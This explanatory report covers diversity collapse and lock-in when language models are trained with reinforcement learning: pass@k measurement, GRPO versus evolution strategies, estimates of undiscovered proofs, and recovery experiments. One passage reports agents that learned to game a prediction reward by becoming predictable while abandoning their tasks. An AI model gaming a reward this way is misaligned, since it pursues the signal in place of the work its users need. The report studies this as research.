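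Researchers can also list the strategies a model uses before training and check which ones survive. *EliteReplay* (2026) does this with BIRD and Spider, two benchmarks in which models write database queries. Models trained with the paper's comparison methods kept only 30 to 39% of their original correct strategies. Its own method, which searches for varied solutions, kept 60 to 62%. On BIRD, the comparison methods made nearly every common strategy rarer, some by as much as 28 percentage points.

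### Which problems can the model still solve?

Losing a strategy may not matter if another one solves the same problems. Researchers measure coverage with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. Model A always solves the first and never the second, while model B solves each one 40% of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
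|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Model A is better for someone who wants a single answer, while Model B is better for someone who can check answers and keep one that works.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually generate n answers per problem, with n larger than k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate for each problem is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

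where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 10, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original "base" models solved more problems when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training progressed,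 while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

The base model could solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones. Lost entropy explained only part of the narrowing, because the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when they raised its sampling temperature until the two models' entropy matched.

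One objection is that a model can get a right answer by luck, but luck can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) gives an example of a test set with only 30 different answers, where a base model solves every problem within 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among 30 answers would be right at least once in 128 attempts about 99% of the time. However, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and 24 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible.

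A stricter measure than pass@k, CoT-Pass@k, counts a correct answer only if an automated judge also accepts the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that this makes little difference for newer models. The average gap between the two measures was 19.7 percentage points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one. Letting models write longer answers raised pass@64 by more than 50 points. The measured limit of a model's ability can therefore depend heavily on how long its answers are allowed to be, so comparisons need the same maximum length for both models.

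A falling total can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if the problems come in a suitable order. However, 256 failures don't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the new successes may be on problems that the base model could already solve, but rarely.

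The losses may come mainly from problems that the base model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can reinforce a wrong approach to these problems until the model is locked into it, before a rare correct answer has been sampled, much as in the earlier example of methods A and B.

### What evolution strategies add to the dispute

Evolution strategies train a model without reinforcing particular answers. They make many copies of the model, change each copy's weights slightly at random, and score the copies on a set of problems. They then move the original's weights towards the changes that scored well. This method may preserve more kinds of solution, because the final model has to work well even when its weights vary a little.

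*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with GRPO, using about the same amount of computation for each. The researchers trained three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a fourth on harder math problems. The table shows averages over six tests for the first three models and over four tests for the fourth.

| Model | Pass@1: base / GRPO / evolution | Pass@32: base / GRPO / evolution |
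|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

In 15 of the 18 comparisons behind the first three rows, GRPO fell below the base model on both pass@16 and pass@32, but average pass@32 fell by at most 1.6 points. Five of the six tests covered tasks other than GSM8K, the one used in training, so some of the loss may be ordinary forgetting. On GSM8K, pass@32 fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points. In the last row, GRPO raised both averages, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

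*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference in a count of individual problems. The study started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and combined three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 52 | 106 |
| Evolution strategies | 84 | 24 |

Another team trained the published reinforcement-learning model in this table, so the method may not be the only difference. For more than a quarter of the 106 lost problems, the entropy of the model's final answers was close to zero. It gave practically the same wrong answer every time, so more attempts would hardly help. Researchers need both entropy and accuracy to detect this, because entropy is also low on problems the model has mastered, and accuracy is also low on problems where it is still trying different approaches.

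Hayes and colleagues also tested majority votes. With enough answers, evolution strategies did better than reinforcement learning, and on two of the three benchmarks the reinforcement-learning model did worse than the base model. Narrowing can therefore harm users whether or not they can check the answers.

### How much has the system not found yet?

A system that searches for new proofs may stop finding any because it has found them all, or because it keeps looking in the same places. Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method for predicting unseen items, may not be enough to distinguish these cases. If f₁ of the N candidates in a batch appear exactly once, the method estimates an f₁/N chance that the next candidate will be one that isn't in the batch.

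To see why, suppose 30 of 100 candidates appear exactly once. If we compare each candidate with the other 99, only those 30 are new, because every other candidate has a duplicate in the batch.

Avestimehr and colleagues point out that this measures repetition within a batch, not the chance of a valid discovery. A system that writes 100 different nonsensical proofs gets an estimate of 100%. A system that draws 100 different proofs from an archive of 10,000 it found long ago gets the same estimate, although neither system has found anything new.

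A low estimate is more informative. If every valid proof in the batch has entered the archive, any valid proof missing from the archive is also missing from the batch. So if the estimate is 1%, the chance that the next candidate is a new valid proof is at most about 1%, apart from sampling error. A low estimate is therefore a sign that the current search is nearly exhausted, but a high one doesn't show that the search will keep finding new valid proofs.

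Avestimehr and colleagues also give a direct estimate, the fraction of candidates that are both valid and absent from the archive. If 3 of 1,000 candidates qualify, the estimate is 0.3%. It requires checking every candidate and describes only what the current model is likely to find. A model that has locked in on a few techniques can score near zero while many valid proofs remain undiscovered.

One way to tell is to run the same check on a saved copy of the original model, using the current archive. If 2% of the original's candidates are new valid proofs, compared with 0.1% of the current model's, training has made the system miss proofs it could once find. If both figures are near zero, the reachable proofs may be exhausted, or both models may be missing the same ones.

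### How long does recovery take?

The most direct test for lock-in is to give the system contrary evidence and measure how long it takes to respond. Suppose a system chooses between A and B, starts with no preference, and sees the rewards of both in every round. A earns more for T rounds, and then the rewards swap.

Without an anchor, A's log-odds lead grows by a fixed amount c each round and reaches cT after T rounds. After the swap, the lead shrinks by c each round, so it takes another T rounds to disappear.

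Now suppose the system retains only 90% of its old lead in each round before adding or subtracting c. The anchored update from earlier does this if its reference treats A and B equally and λ = 1/9. After T rounds, the lead is

10c(1 − 0.9^T),

which never exceeds 10c. After n rounds with the rewards swapped, it is

0.9^n × (lead at the swap + 10c) − 10c.

This reaches zero when 0.9^n = 10c/(lead at the swap + 10c). The lead is at most 10c, so the right-hand side is at least one half, and n is at most ln 2/ln(1/0.9), or 6.6. Recovery therefore takes at most seven rounds, regardless of the size of c or how long the first phase lasted.

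| Rounds before the swap | Recovery, no anchor | Recovery, 99% retained | Recovery, 90% retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 49 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 69 | 7 |

Recovery is much slower if the system gets feedback only on the option it picks. Suppose A leads by 10 in log-odds, so the system picks B about once in 22,000 rounds, and A then stops earning rewards. If a missing reward leaves the scores unchanged, the unanchored system needs about 15,000 rounds for an even chance of trying B again. The system that retains 90% of its lead each round needs only 17, because the lead shrinks even without new evidence.

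A real system may not recover within the time researchers allow. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language-model agents with GRPO and an additional reward for accurate predictions. The agents learned to be predictable instead of doing their tasks, and their success rate fell to zero. In one run, 70 steps after the collapse, the researchers removed the part of the training method that had amplified the prediction reward, but success was still zero at all 11 later checks. In another, they gradually reduced the prediction reward to zero, and the agents did not recover during the last 30 or so steps.

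Entropy rose again after these collapses, but the agents remained useless, so anyone who tracked only entropy could have mistaken the rise for a recovery. The agents may have failed to recover because they received hardly any contrary evidence, rather than because they resisted it. When every answer in a group fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

### Comparing an intervention with doing nothing

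A system that improves after an intervention might have improved anyway. The changes in diversity when ChatGPT's versions changed were hard to interpret partly because no comparison group kept the old version. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning*, propose a framework that addresses this by copying a stalled system. One copy continues as before, another gets help, and a third gets the same amount of misleading help, which shows whether the content of the help matters or any disturbance would have the same effect. Researchers then test separately whether the system's decisions changed, whether its results improved, and whether the effect lasted.

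They applied this to DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They counted training as stalled when the success rate varied by less than five percentage points over five successive checks. Some copies then learned from examples of an expert's actions, and others from examples with the actions systematically swapped. All copies received another 100,000 steps of ordinary training. The table shows averages over 30 runs. Policy change measures how much a copy's action probabilities differ from those of the copy that continued alone, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

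| Help given to the stalled agent | Policy change | Success on new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| 1,000 correct examples | 0.60 | 0% |
| 10,000 correct examples | 0.72 | 22% |
| 20,000 correct examples | 0.80 | 66% |
| 20,000 misleading examples | 0.83 | 0% |

The misleading examples changed behaviour at least as much as the correct ones did but produced no success, so a large change in a system's choices is not evidence of recovery. But 1,000 correct examples also changed the policy without any success, and a larger number of them worked. Researchers who saw no improvement from a small intervention could wrongly conclude that the system could not recover.

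Wu and colleagues also calculate the least that an intervention must change. Suppose the system would succeed with probability p₀ if left alone, and the intervention raises this to p₁. The KL divergence between what happens with and without the intervention is then at least

p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

Raising the success rate from 40% to 50% requires a divergence of at least 0.02, while raising it from 1% to 50% requires at least 1.61. But a system can also change a great deal without improving, as the misleading examples show.

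The experiment is a limited test of lock-in because its agents had never learned the task, so no early success had come to dominate their behaviour. Wu and colleagues also stress that a lasting improvement doesn't show that the old behaviour has become unstable. The agent may have moved to a better behaviour while the old one remains just as hard to leave.

An experiment with simulated ants shows how to find where a system stores its preference. After the capacities of several delivery routes changed, the researchers guided four of the 32 ants for one round, either to the new high-capacity route or to random routes. They then swapped only the pheromone maps between matched runs. Maps from runs where ants had been guided to the high-capacity route raised later deliveries by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points across three networks, even though the ants followed the same rule and the routes had the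 same recent traffic. A similar swap could show whether an AI agent's fixed habit comes from its model or from its saved notes.

### Which measures warn early?

Reversal tests can give an early warning if researchers run them on saved copies during training. Suppose recovery takes 10 rounds for a copy saved at round 10, and 20 rounds for one saved at round 20. The lead is then growing with no sign of a limit, whereas with 90% retention, recovery would take 5 and 6 rounds. The designer can add an anchor while recovery is still quick. For a language model, swapping the rewards would mean rewarding wrong answers, so a better test is to start rewarding a second valid method more than the favourite.

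A drop in how often the system tries an option also gives an early warning, because it comes before the system loses that option. The number of strategies a model uses usually falls before pass@k does, since a problem becomes unsolvable only when the model loses the last strategy that works on it. Researchers can also detect narrowing while the archive is still growing by comparing new discoveries with those of the original model.

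Falling entropy is also an early warning sign of lock-in, but it often gives false alarms. In Jia and colleagues' test, temporarily raising entropy didn't lead to a higher plateau. A fall in entropy is therefore mainly a reason to run the other tests.

A drop in pass@k at hundreds of attempts mostly confirms a loss that has already happened, and so does a long stall. *ROAR* (2026) found that stalled runs of AI-driven search typically went on to improve less than 15% of the time, and only around 4% of the time after longer stalls. Every ten more steps without progress cut the odds of escaping the stall by 9%. But a stall doesn't prove lock-in, because a run that has already found the best solution can't improve either.

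The strongest confirmation of lock-in is that the system doesn't recover after researchers remove the cause, but this evidence comes last. In the experiments with prediction rewards, the two larger models' scores rose for a while before they collapsed, so the score gave no early warning.
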